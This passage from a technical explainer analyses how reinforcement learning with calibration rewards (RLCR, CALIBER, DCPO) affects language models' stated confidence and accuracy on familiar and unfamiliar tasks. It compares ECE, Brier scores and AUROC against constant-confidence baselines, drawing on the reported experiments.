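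A predictor that assigns every individual their true probability is multicalibrated for any collection of groups, so multicalibration doesn't conflict with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that any predictor can be made multicalibrated without increasing its squared distance from the true probabilities.

Groups can also be weighted, and this connects multicalibration to distribution shift. Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ be the frequency of question $x$ in the source data, used for training, and in the target data, where someone uses the model. Let $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, and write $q(x)$ for the model's confidence on question $x$, with $c$ for the outcome as before. If the chance of success on each question is the same in both, then

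$$\mathbb{E}_S[\,w(x)\,(c - q(x))\,] = \mathbb{E}_T[\,c - q(x)\,].$$

The right side is accuracy minus average confidence on the target. The left side is a weighted version of the same gap on the source, so a model with no weighted gap on the source has no average gap on the target. When the share of hard questions rises from 50% to 90%, the weight is 0.2 for easy questions and 1.8 for hard ones. Model A's confidence is 0.3 too low on easy questions and 0.3 too high on hard ones, so the left side is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 - 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.3 = -0.24$, which matches the gap found earlier. Model B has no gap on easy or hard questions, so it has no gap however the two are weighted.

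Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use multicalibration to estimate averages in a target population that differs from the surveyed one, the source. The standard method uses records from the target to estimate weights, then reweights the source data, and must be repeated for each new target. A predictor is universally adaptable if, after training on the source alone, it estimates the average in any target almost as well as the standard method. They prove that a multicalibrated predictor has this property. Its error exceeds the standard method's by at most its remaining calibration error plus a term for how badly the chosen class of weights fits the actual shift between populations.

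They tested this by predicting deaths within 15 years from one American health survey and applying the predictions to another. The death rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target. An ordinary predictor missed the target rate by 1.1 points, a multicalibrated one by 0.5, and reweighting the source data by 2.4. But multicalibration raised the error for people aged 75 and over from 0.5 to 2.2 points. In a second experiment, on voting, a predictor multicalibrated with decision trees did well when the simulated shift also followed a decision tree but had considerable error when it followed a logistic formula, so the groups used for multicalibration have to be chosen to anticipate the shift.

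The theorem also guarantees less than calibration, because Kim and colleagues use a weaker condition, often called multiaccuracy, that controls only the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A model could satisfy it on a new test while being overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. Calibration carries over to the target if the weighted gap is zero at each confidence level separately and the class of weights includes $w$.

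All of this assumes covariate shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends multicalibration to concept shift, where the link between questions and outcomes varies, by letting the weights depend on the outcome as well as the question. If the class of weights covers every target of interest, adjusting the confidence values afterwards can barely improve the squared error in any of them. But someone has to specify the possible shifts in advance, and if the class is rich enough, no predictor satisfies the condition. Wu and colleagues point out that no single predictor is best everywhere under concept shift.

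### What follows for reasoning models

A reasoning model trained for calibration on one dataset meets none of the multi-domain conditions. A single domain satisfies the requirement of more than $2d$ domains only if $d = 0$, meaning there were no spurious features to learn.

A model that reached the optimum of the RLCR reward would be multicalibrated for every group within the training data, so it would stay calibrated if the mix of those groups changed. But the incentive to reach that optimum can be tiny. If Model B corrected its confidence on the 20 hard history questions from 0.3 to 0.15, its average reward would rise from 0.45 by only $0.2 \times 0.15^2 = 0.0045$. Training could easily leave that error in place, and a later test made up of such questions would show the full gap of 0.15.

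Reweighting the training data cannot extend the optimum's guarantee to new subjects. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions under which reweighting source data can reveal the error on a target: the link between inputs and labels must stay the same, and the source must cover everything in the target. HotpotQA contains no algebra problems, so no weighting of it can stand in for an algebra test. Whether calibration transfers between the two has to be tested, and *CALIBER* (2026) concludes from its own tests that calibration under such shifts remains challenging.

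In theory, training on many domains where the model's accuracy differs should help, because the model is then penalised for giving the same confidence everywhere. Penalising calibration error in each domain should also help, because it stops overconfidence in one domain from cancelling out underconfidence in another when the domains are pooled. Methods that make a classifier's features similar across domains may help further. In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021), classifiers trained on four maps of the video game StarCraft II and calibrated on four others had a lower ECE on two unseen maps when they used such features.

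Confidence should also transfer better if it depends on how the reasoning went, because the model then has more information than the question alone. Suppose Model B solves each hard question a second way. On the first test, the two results agree on a quarter of the hard questions. The model is right 90% of the time when they agree and 10% when they don't, which averages to 30%. On a new test, the results never agree, and its success rate on hard questions falls to 10%. A model that judges by difficulty alone would still state 0.3. One that states 0.9 after agreement and 0.1 after disagreement stays calibrated on both tests. The drop in success rate looks like concept shift if the model considers only the question, but it is just a change of mix once the model also considers agreement.

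This works only if a given level of agreement implies the same chance of being correct on both tests, and what such signals indicate can also change from one test to another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a calibration method that relies on the link between a model's token probabilities and the agreement among its answers. The method had a low ECE on familiar data, but when it was moved from one mathematics dataset to another, it did worse than the raw token probabilities. The written reasoning may also omit information that determines whether the answer is correct. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), which uses signals from the reasoning in multicalibration, cites evidence that language models acting as judges can only partly infer from a step's text how it affects correctness.

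## The MIT experiment: train on one task, test on others

To test whether calibration carries over to new tasks, Damani and colleagues trained one group of models on HotpotQA and tested them on mathematics, science and trivia. They trained another group on mathematics and tested them on HotpotQA and other questions. In both cases, the models' stated confidence on the new tasks was much better calibrated on average than that of models trained with ordinary RLVR. However, a model could have achieved much of that improvement by stating the same moderate confidence every time.

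### How they trained and tested the models

Most of the experiments started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of attempts at each question, 32 in this case, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

The RLCR model writes its output in a fixed order: reasoning, answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Training also rewards it for following this format, with the same weight as the calibration reward. In the HotpotQA experiments, its prompt includes instructions to list specific doubts and not to suggest fixes. The RLVR model writes only the reasoning and the answer.

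The HotpotQA training set has 20,000 questions, modified as described earlier. A third keep both key paragraphs, a third keep one, and a third keep neither. One example asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with both key paragraphs missing. The RLCR model notes that he appeared in French and Italian films, answers "French" and states a confidence of 0.4. The RLVR model answers "American". The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", and the grader accepts only an exact match, so both answers count as wrong. A model trained with this grader learns to predict whether a strict grader will accept its answer. On four of the six other datasets, a language model judges whether the answer matches the reference, and it is probably more forgiving.

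For mathematics, the researchers took 15,000 problems with numerical answers from the Big-Math collection and left out those that an older 8-billion-parameter model solved more than 70% of the time.

The researchers compared RLCR with several other ways of getting a confidence value. To get one from the RLVR model, they added a sentence to the end of its output saying that thinking time was over and asking for a number from 0 to 100. This is a weak baseline because the model had no training in assessing its answers and no space to do so. The separate classifiers are a stronger baseline. Each is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the RLVR model's solution, then estimates the chance that the answer is correct. One was trained with a log loss and another with the Brier score. The researchers also trained a probe and tried using the probability that the RLVR model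 had assigned to its own answer.

### Calibration after training on HotpotQA

The table shows results on the ordinary HotpotQA test, where both key paragraphs are present, and average results on six datasets the model had not trained on. The classifier is the log-loss version, which had the lowest ECE of the alternatives on those six datasets. The last row is calculated from the published accuracies, as explained below.

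| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Six others: accuracy | Six others: ECE | Six others: Brier | Six others: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
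| RLCR's answers, all given 0.44 | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.50 | 56.2% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

MIT News reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90% on both familiar and new tasks. The reduction was about that large on HotpotQA, but on the six other datasets it averaged a little over 50% relative to RLVR.

Almost nine tenths of RLCR's improvement over RLVR in average ECE on the six other datasets could be achieved without judging individual answers. The RLCR model was right 44% of the time on held-out questions of the kind it was trained on. If it had given 0.44 as its confidence in every answer in the other datasets, its average ECE would have been 0.24, compared with 0.46 for RLVR and 0.21 for RLCR as trained. The best classifier's ECE is no better than the result of using 0.44 throughout.

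The version mentioned earlier, which applies the calibration reward only to a finished RLVR model's assessment of its answers, behaved almost exactly like such a constant. Although its ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, its AUROC was only 0.53, and its Brier score of 0.24 is what a base-rate predictor would get at the same accuracy. On the six other datasets, its ECE was 0.25.

RLCR did more than this. Its AUROC of 0.68 on unfamiliar datasets is almost as high as on HotpotQA, and its Brier score is 0.05 lower than the constant's. Its stated confidence ranged from 0 to 1, while the RLVR model's was nearly always above 0.9. These figures are the main evidence that RLCR taught the model something about individual answers, and the ECE adds little to it.

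The per-dataset results show where the gains come from. The base-rate column gives $a(1-a)$ for the RLCR model's accuracy on each dataset.

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE: RLVR | ECE: classifier | ECE: RLCR | Brier: RLCR | Brier: base rate | AUROC: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
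| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

RLCR beat the base-rate predictor, a demanding baseline, only on TriviaQA. It tied on MATH-500 and lost on the other four datasets. The remaining error came from confidence that was too high on the hardest dataset and too low on the easiest ones. If the model was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and consistently underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 0.46 on the first and 0.61 on the second, while accuracy differed by 79 points. The model's confidence was often useful for ranking answers within a dataset,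 including in mathematics, but it reflected only part of the difference in difficulty between datasets.

CommonsenseQA is the one dataset where RLCR made calibration worse than RLVR did. Damani and colleagues point out that the RLVR model gives high confidence to every answer, which happens to match a dataset where it is right 91% of the time. They are right, and RLCR's much higher AUROC there (0.73 against 0.50) supports their explanation. But the same reasoning applies to RLCR. Confidence near the middle of the scale will produce a fairly low ECE on GPQA and MATH-500, where accuracy is between 40% and 50%, whether or not that confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. RLCR's AUROC on GPQA is 0.55, barely better than chance.

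RLCR has a better average ECE than the classifier only because of SimpleQA. Without that dataset, the classifier would average 0.16 and RLCR 0.18. RLCR would still have a clear lead on AUROC, 0.69 to 0.60. Damani and colleagues acknowledge the large variation between datasets and write that error on unfamiliar tasks remains "often high in an absolute sense".

These results are also relevant to selective answering, although the researchers did not set a threshold and count the errors. As explained earlier, accuracy minus the Brier score is a weighted total of a model's scores across every possible confidence threshold for answering. On the six datasets, that total is 0.35 for RLCR, 0.30 for RLCR's answers with a constant confidence of 0.44, 0.27 for the classifier and 0.08 for RLVR. Someone deciding which answers to accept should therefore do better on average with RLCR's confidence than with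 the alternatives, but most of the advantage over RLVR comes from no longer claiming near certainty.

### The claim about accuracy

In their conference abstract, Damani and colleagues claim "no loss in accuracy", both on the training task and elsewhere. On their project page, they describe accuracy as "on par (or better)". In slides from an October 2025 workshop, they state that accuracy on unfamiliar datasets does not improve for any method. The numbers mostly support this last account, which is the most cautious.

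After training on HotpotQA, the RLCR model was 2.3 points more accurate than the RLVR model across the six other datasets. Nearly all of this difference came from mathematics, where the RLCR model was 6.8 points ahead on MATH-500 and 6.2 ahead on GSM8K. On MATH-500, RLVR training reduced accuracy from the base model's 46.8% to 38.6%. RLCR mostly avoided this loss but did not improve on the base model. On GSM8K, the RLCR model beat both the base and RLVR models by more than chance in the choice of questions would explain.

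The calibration reward may not have caused this gain. The model writes its analysis after the answer, so the analysis could not have corrected it. The researchers also trained the two models with different prompts. When they replaced the Brier penalty with a log penalty, calibration improved just as much (ECE on the six datasets was again 0.21), but accuracy was 53.6%, slightly below RLVR's.

The gain also failed to appear with other starting models. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Qwen3-8B, a newer Alibaba model. These are averages over the six unfamiliar datasets:

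| Starting model | Accuracy: RLVR | Accuracy: RLCR | ECE: base | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR | AUROC: RLVR | AUROC: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 50.8% | 49.3% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.5% | 65.6% | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

ECE and AUROC improved on unfamiliar datasets for all three models, which is more convincing than a result from one model. But on HotpotQA itself, RLCR's AUROC was only 0.58 for both additional models. OLMo's Brier score there was no better than a base-rate predictor's, and Qwen3's was worse.

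The table also weakens the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration. RLVR raised ECE on unfamiliar datasets by 0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.01 for Qwen3-8B and not at all for OLMo. On HotpotQA, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose closer to the model's already very high confidence.

### Training on mathematics

The mathematics experiment is a harder test of the general claim because none of the five unfamiliar datasets (HotpotQA, TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA and GPQA) is a mathematics dataset. The familiar results are averages over Big-Math, MATH-500 and GSM8K. This time the Brier-trained classifier had the lowest ECE of the alternatives on the unfamiliar datasets.

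| | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Five others: accuracy | Five others: ECE | Five others: Brier | Five others: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLVR with classifier | 72.9% | 0.09 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
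| RLCR after warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

On mathematics itself, plain RLCR is no better calibrated than the classifier and clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar datasets, its ECE is 0.02 lower than the classifier's, and their Brier scores are equal. But the classifier's result depends on picking the best version after seeing the test results. The log-loss classifier, which did best after HotpotQA training, has an average ECE of 0.33 here, so a developer who had to choose a classifier in advance might have done much worse than with RLCR.

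Stating a constant confidence compares even better with the RLCR model here than in the HotpotQA experiment. The model was right on 69% of held-out Big-Math problems. If it had stated 0.69 for every answer on the five unfamiliar datasets, its average ECE would have been 0.26 and its Brier score 0.28, practically the same as its actual scores. The AUROC of 0.60 shows that the model had learned something about which answers to trust, but this barely reduced its overall error as measured by the Brier score.

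Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 1.6 points lower than with RLVR. Most of this comes from GPQA, where the difference was 6.7 points, but GPQA has only 448 questions, so chance could explain much of the gap. On SimpleQA, accuracy was 12.0%, compared with 15.2% with RLVR, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. "No loss" is therefore a fair description of the HotpotQA averages for Qwen2.5-7B but too generous for the unfamiliar datasets. The intervals account only for the choice of test questions, and another training run could give different results.

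The last row of the table shows an attempt to improve the written analyses, which tended to be generic on mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 analyze 500 of the base model's solutions and trained the model to imitate those analyses. This supervised warm-up produced the best calibration in the experiment but reduced accuracy on unfamiliar datasets to 43.8%, four points below the base model.

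Most of the accuracy lost after the warm-up came from how the model formatted its answers. Damani and colleagues first suspected that it had forgotten some of its abilities, but when they read its outputs, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an apparently random number in the answer field. After they added an instruction not to do this on questions unrelated to mathematics, accuracy rose to 49.8%.

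With the extra instruction, ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. The misplaced numbers may have made the original model look better at self-assessment, because a random number is easy to recognise as a wrong answer to a history question. The original version had the lowest calibration error of the three but was the least useful as measured, as before, by accuracy minus the Brier score. It scored 0.20 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.23 for plain RLCR and 0.25 for the version with the extra instruction.

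### Why confidence might transfer

Damani and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why RLCR generalises better than the alternatives. Writing about uncertainty may let the model reflect on its answer. The model's accuracy also changes during training, so it has to keep adjusting its confidence, which may make the skill more robust. Finally, the model may judge its answers better than a separate classifier can because it has access to the internal representations that produced them.

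The MIT researchers did not design an experiment to separate these explanations, but some of their results are relevant. When they trained a version of RLCR without the written analysis, its ECE on unfamiliar datasets was 0.26, compared with 0.21 for the full method. The analysis therefore seems to help, though the version without it still had a much lower ECE than RLVR.

In another experiment, the researchers trained classifiers of three sizes on the outputs of the RLVR and RLCR models, after removing the stated confidence from the RLCR outputs. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters made better predictions when trained on the RLCR outputs, while those with 7 billion did about equally well on either set. The researchers conclude that the RLCR model's analysis contains information that a small classifier cannot extract from the solution alone.

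The classifiers in this comparison read outputs from two different models, so something other than the analysis could account for the difference. Even with the number removed, the analysis can still express confidence in words. In the Jacques Sernas example, it ends by describing confidence in the answer as "relatively low", which a small classifier could easily learn to use.

Shared representations may not be a sufficient explanation. In the version that applied the calibration reward only to the analysis and confidence, one model still produced both the answer and the confidence, yet its AUROC on unfamiliar datasets was 0.57, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. Its reward no longer trained the answers directly, so its accuracy probably changed much less during training, as the second hypothesis would require. But the experiment also changed the starting point. This version began from the RLVR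 model, and Damani and colleagues suspect that RLVR leaves a model with too little variety in its outputs to learn well from further training.

On mathematics problems, some information about whether the model's answers were correct was available without calibration training. The probability that the HotpotQA-trained RLVR model assigned to its own answer had an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH-500 and 0.78 on GSM8K, higher than RLCR's stated confidence on either dataset. On TriviaQA, that probability was no better than chance, while RLCR's stated confidence reached 0.73. RLCR may therefore have taught the model to report information it already had about its mathematics answers, while adding new information about its factual ones.

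### Voting and consistency

If a model answers the same question several times, its confidence can help choose among the answers. The simplest method takes the answer with the highest confidence. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidence behind each answer, so an answer given twice at 0.3 loses to one given once at 0.8. Damani and colleagues tested both methods with the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model, averaging over all seven datasets. The weighted vote was the most accurate, followed by an ordinary majority vote and then by taking the highest-confidence answer. Accuracy rose with more samples under every method.

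Better calibration does not necessarily improve accuracy with these methods, though the researchers conclude that it will. A model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence is calibrated, but weighting its votes by that number changes nothing. The weighted vote helps only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. RLCR's advantage in the vote is therefore further evidence of discrimination. It also makes confidence useful for getting more correct answers, though this requires running the model many times.

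The researchers also kept an answer fixed, sampled several analyses of it and averaged the resulting confidences. The Brier score improved, as it must when the individual confidences differ. For confidences $q_1, \ldots, q_K$ with average $\bar q$, and outcome $c$,

$$(\bar q - c)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(q_k - c)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(q_k - \bar q)^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the confidences across analyses, which is exactly how much averaging helps. For most answers the confidences varied little, and in their slides Damani and colleagues call the gains modest. The low variance also means that a user who asks twice about the same answer will usually get a similar confidence. Confidence varied more when the model also generated new reasoning and new answers, so it did depend on what the model had written.

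Confidences in rival answers to the same question, which should add up to no more than 1, were less consistent. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, though by much less than the RLVR model's. Even a total of 1 is too high if all the sampled answers may be wrong. On SimpleQA, where the model is right about one time in eight, the total should usually be well under 1.

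None of these tests measures whether the answers themselves are consistent from one run to the next. The main evaluations used the model's single most likely output for each question, so they don't show whether RLCR makes a model more likely to repeat its correct answers.

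## Later training experiments and the price in accuracy

In 2026 several other groups trained models with the RLCR reward as a baseline for their own methods. The MIT experiment alone could not settle whether calibration also carries over to new tasks with other models and training set-ups, or whether training for calibration lowers accuracy. In the later experiments calibration did carry over, with RLCR having a lower ECE than RLVR on unfamiliar tasks in every comparison below. The groups' results on accuracy were much less consistent.

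### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER*, published in June 2026 by Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, provides the most informative comparison. The researchers compared RLVR, RLCR and simplified versions of three rival methods, using the same starting model, data and algorithm for each. They ran the comparison with a model of 7 billion parameters and again with one of 30 billion. The training data were the mathematics problems with numerical answers that the MIT group had selected.

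Their own method asks the model for its confidence twice. Before it reasons, the model states its chance of solving the question. After it has answered, it states the chance that this particular answer is correct. The second number can use information that didn't exist when the model wrote the first. In one example, a person catches flu, 196 people have had it after two rounds of infection, and the question is how many people each patient infects per round. The 7B model began with a confidence of 0.8. It then set up the wrong equation, got about 13.5 where the question asked for a whole number, answered 14 and lowered its confidence to 0.3. (The right equation is $(1+x)^2 = 196$, which gives 13.)

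During training, the model makes 32 attempts at each question. The target for the first confidence is $\hat p$, the share of those attempts that succeed. The target for the second is the outcome $c$ of the attempt itself, 1 or 0, as in RLCR. Each attempt earns

$$R = c + F + \bigl[1-(q_{\text{pre}}-\hat p)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(q_{\text{post}}-c)^2\bigr],$$

where $F$ is 1 if the output follows the required format.

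The choice of target matters more when the model states its confidence after answering than when it does so before reasoning. Suppose a model solves a question in half of its attempts, and its work distinguishes attempts with a 0.9 chance of being right from attempts with a 0.1 chance. If the target is the attempt's own outcome, the best response after answering is to state 0.9 or 0.1. If the target is the group's success rate, the best response is to state about 0.5 every time, which ignores the information in the work. Before reasoning, a single outcome and the group's success rate have the same average, so the model's best estimate of its chance of success is the best response to either target, and the group's rate is less noisy.

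The first confidence is hard to train for another reason. All 32 attempts share one target, so if the model states 0.8 before each of them, that confidence earns the same reward every time. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so it then has no difference in reward to learn from. The Cohere researchers found that the first confidences collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. They therefore began by training the first confidence alone, for 400 of the 500 steps with the 7B model and for 100 with the 30B model.

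### What a constant would score on the new questions

The researchers tested the models on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using the confidence each model stated after its answer. The accuracy and base-rate score in the table are for the CALIBER model.

| Test and model size | Accuracy | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR | ECE: CALIBER | Brier: RLCR | Brier: CALIBER | Brier: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
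| GPQA, 7B | 38.2% | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.265 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 63.0% | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 5.0% | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.399 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| GPQA, 30B | 58.0% | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.260 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 57.0% | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.197 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| SimpleQA, 30B | 4.9% | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.268 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

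RLCR's ECE is far below RLVR's on all six lines, and CALIBER's is lower still. But CALIBER does not always have a better Brier score than a base-rate predictor, which gives every answer the same confidence. On SimpleQA, giving every answer of the 7B model a confidence of 0.05 would produce a Brier score of about 0.05, less than a third of CALIBER's 0.163. On TriviaQA, CALIBER's 0.173 is clearly better than the predictor's 0.233. On GPQA, CALIBER does slightly worse than the predictor at 7B and better at 30B.

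Scoring worse than the base-rate predictor is not a serious failure, because that predictor is set using the test accuracy, which the models don't have in advance. A constant confidence of 0.5 requires no such information and gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any test. Averaged over the three tests, the 7B model scores 0.29 after RLCR and 0.19 after CALIBER. The RLCR model would therefore have scored better by giving 0.5 for every answer. This is because RLCR left it far too confident about the obscure facts in SimpleQA. The 30B model averages 0.24 after RLCR, only slightly better than the constant.

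In the MIT mathematics experiment, RLCR's calibration on unfamiliar tasks cannot be explained by the model repeating its average accuracy from training. The 7B RLCR model was right on 79% of held-out mathematics problems, and a constant confidence of 0.79 would have had an average ECE of 0.43 on the three unfamiliar tests, compared with RLCR's 0.29.

One of the rival methods accidentally tested the effect of a constant confidence. It asks for a confidence only before reasoning, and at 30B the model learned to give nearly every question the same number. On mathematics it looked well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.51, close to chance. On each of the unfamiliar tests, its accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.80, so it evidently kept stating 0.80 even on SimpleQA, where it was right 5% of the time. Its average ECE across the unfamiliar tests was 0.38, against 0.24 for RLCR,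 so RLCR had taught the 30B model more than a memorised average.

For the CALIBER models, the published averages for right and wrong answers show how far confidence followed difficulty:

| | Mathematics | TriviaQA | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: accuracy | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 7B: confidence before reasoning | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 7B: confidence after answering | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
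| 30B: accuracy | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 30B: confidence before reasoning | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 30B: confidence after answering | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

After training only on mathematics, the 7B model was most confident about trivia (TriviaQA), less confident about graduate science, and least confident about obscure facts (SimpleQA), which is the right order. But from TriviaQA to SimpleQA, its accuracy fell by 58 points and its confidence by only 37.

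The Cohere researchers suggest that the early estimate helps because it captures signs of difficulty, topic and format, so the model can use the final estimate to judge the answer. The 7B figures fit this explanation, but the 30B figures don't. The 30B model was about 90% confident before reasoning on every test, yet its final confidence dropped sharply on the hard ones, so the information that lowered it must have come from the reasoning or the answer.

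At 7B, the models trained with CALIBER and RLCR were about equally good at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Both had an average AUROC of 0.69 over the three unfamiliar tests, up from 0.65 for the starting model. So CALIBER's lower calibration error at 7B comes from an overall level of confidence that is closer to the model's accuracy. At 30B, CALIBER also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.70 for RLCR.

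The researchers also trained a version with the two targets exchanged. At 7B, this version was slightly better calibrated than CALIBER on mathematics (ECE 0.024 against 0.028) but much worse on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). A developer who checked calibration only on the training subject would have picked the exchanged version. The targets may not have caused the difference, because the exchanged version received a reward for correct answers throughout its 500 steps, while the 7B CALIBER model received one only in the last 100 and so had less time to specialise in mathematics.

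### Does calibration training cost accuracy?

On mathematics, RLCR lowered the Cohere models' accuracy by only 0.3 points at 7B and 0.7 at 30B, in line with the near-equal accuracy in the MIT experiment. On GPQA, the 30B model scored 42.8% after RLCR, compared with 59.9% after RLVR and 54.0% before either training. The test has only 198 questions, but a gap of 17 points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. However, the gap comes from one training run, and the 7B model showed no such loss (38.7% after RLCR and 38.6% after RLVR).

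The Cohere researchers do not explain the drop. One possible cause is formatting. Their GPQA grader checks for the letter of the correct option, and the MIT group found that a model trained on numerical problems sometimes answered with a number when the question required something else. Nobody has reported checking whether the 30B model does this.

Ma and colleagues argue that a loss of accuracy is built into rewards like RLCR's. Consider a single question on which the model is overconfident, and suppose that its right attempts carry somewhat higher confidence than its wrong ones. A training step that improves accuracy makes the right attempts more frequent, which raises the model's average confidence. Calibration requires average confidence to fall. The two goals therefore seem to pull the model's parameters in opposite directions. In their proof, the agreement between the two directions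 equals

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar q}\,\mathrm{Cov}(c, q),$$

where $\bar q$ is the average confidence and $\ell$ is a penalty for the gap between $\bar q$ and accuracy. The first factor is negative for an overconfident model and the covariance is positive by assumption, so the product is negative.

The proof has a gap because it treats the accuracy inside the penalty as fixed, although the training step raises accuracy. Suppose half of the attempts are right, with a confidence of 0.9 on the right ones and 0.8 on the wrong ones. Average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 above accuracy. If a step raises accuracy to 0.6, average confidence rises to 0.86 and the excess shrinks to 0.26. In general, making right attempts more frequent can't raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy, because confidence lies between 0 and 1.

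RLCR also penalises each attempt separately rather than penalising the average. In the same example, the average penalty is 0.64 for a wrong attempt and 0.01 for a right one, so the calibration term, like the correctness term, favours right answers. It favours wrong answers only at confidences below 0.5, where the bonus for correctness outweighs it, as explained earlier. This conflict is therefore least likely in overconfident models.

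RLCR could still lower accuracy in another way. Suppose two attempts reach the right answer with equally sound reasoning, but one states a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.5. RLCR gives them rewards of 0.99 and 0.75. The training algorithm then reinforces the first attempt more strongly, including its reasoning, even though the rewards differ only because of the stated confidence. Over many questions, this adds noise to what the model learns about reasoning.

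The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), would remove that noise. It rewards the reasoning and the answer only for correctness, and the confidence only for calibration. The target for the confidence is halfway between the attempt's own outcome and the success rate of its group. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged its results over five sets of competition problems:

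| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 60.4% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.13 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.26 |

The ECE for RLVR comes from a second evaluation, in which the researchers asked the model to state its confidence. Its accuracy fell to 57.4%, so part of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy might come from the extra instruction. But DCPO uses the same instruction and loses no accuracy, and the last row suggests that separating the rewards helps.

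The size of RLCR's accuracy loss is uncertain because about three quarters of the gap comes from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. On MATH-500, the largest of the five sets, RLCR reached 90.2% and RLVR 90.4%. The direction of the gap is more consistent. Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on programming and two other models on mathematics, and RLCR was again less accurate than RLVR on all thirteen tests.

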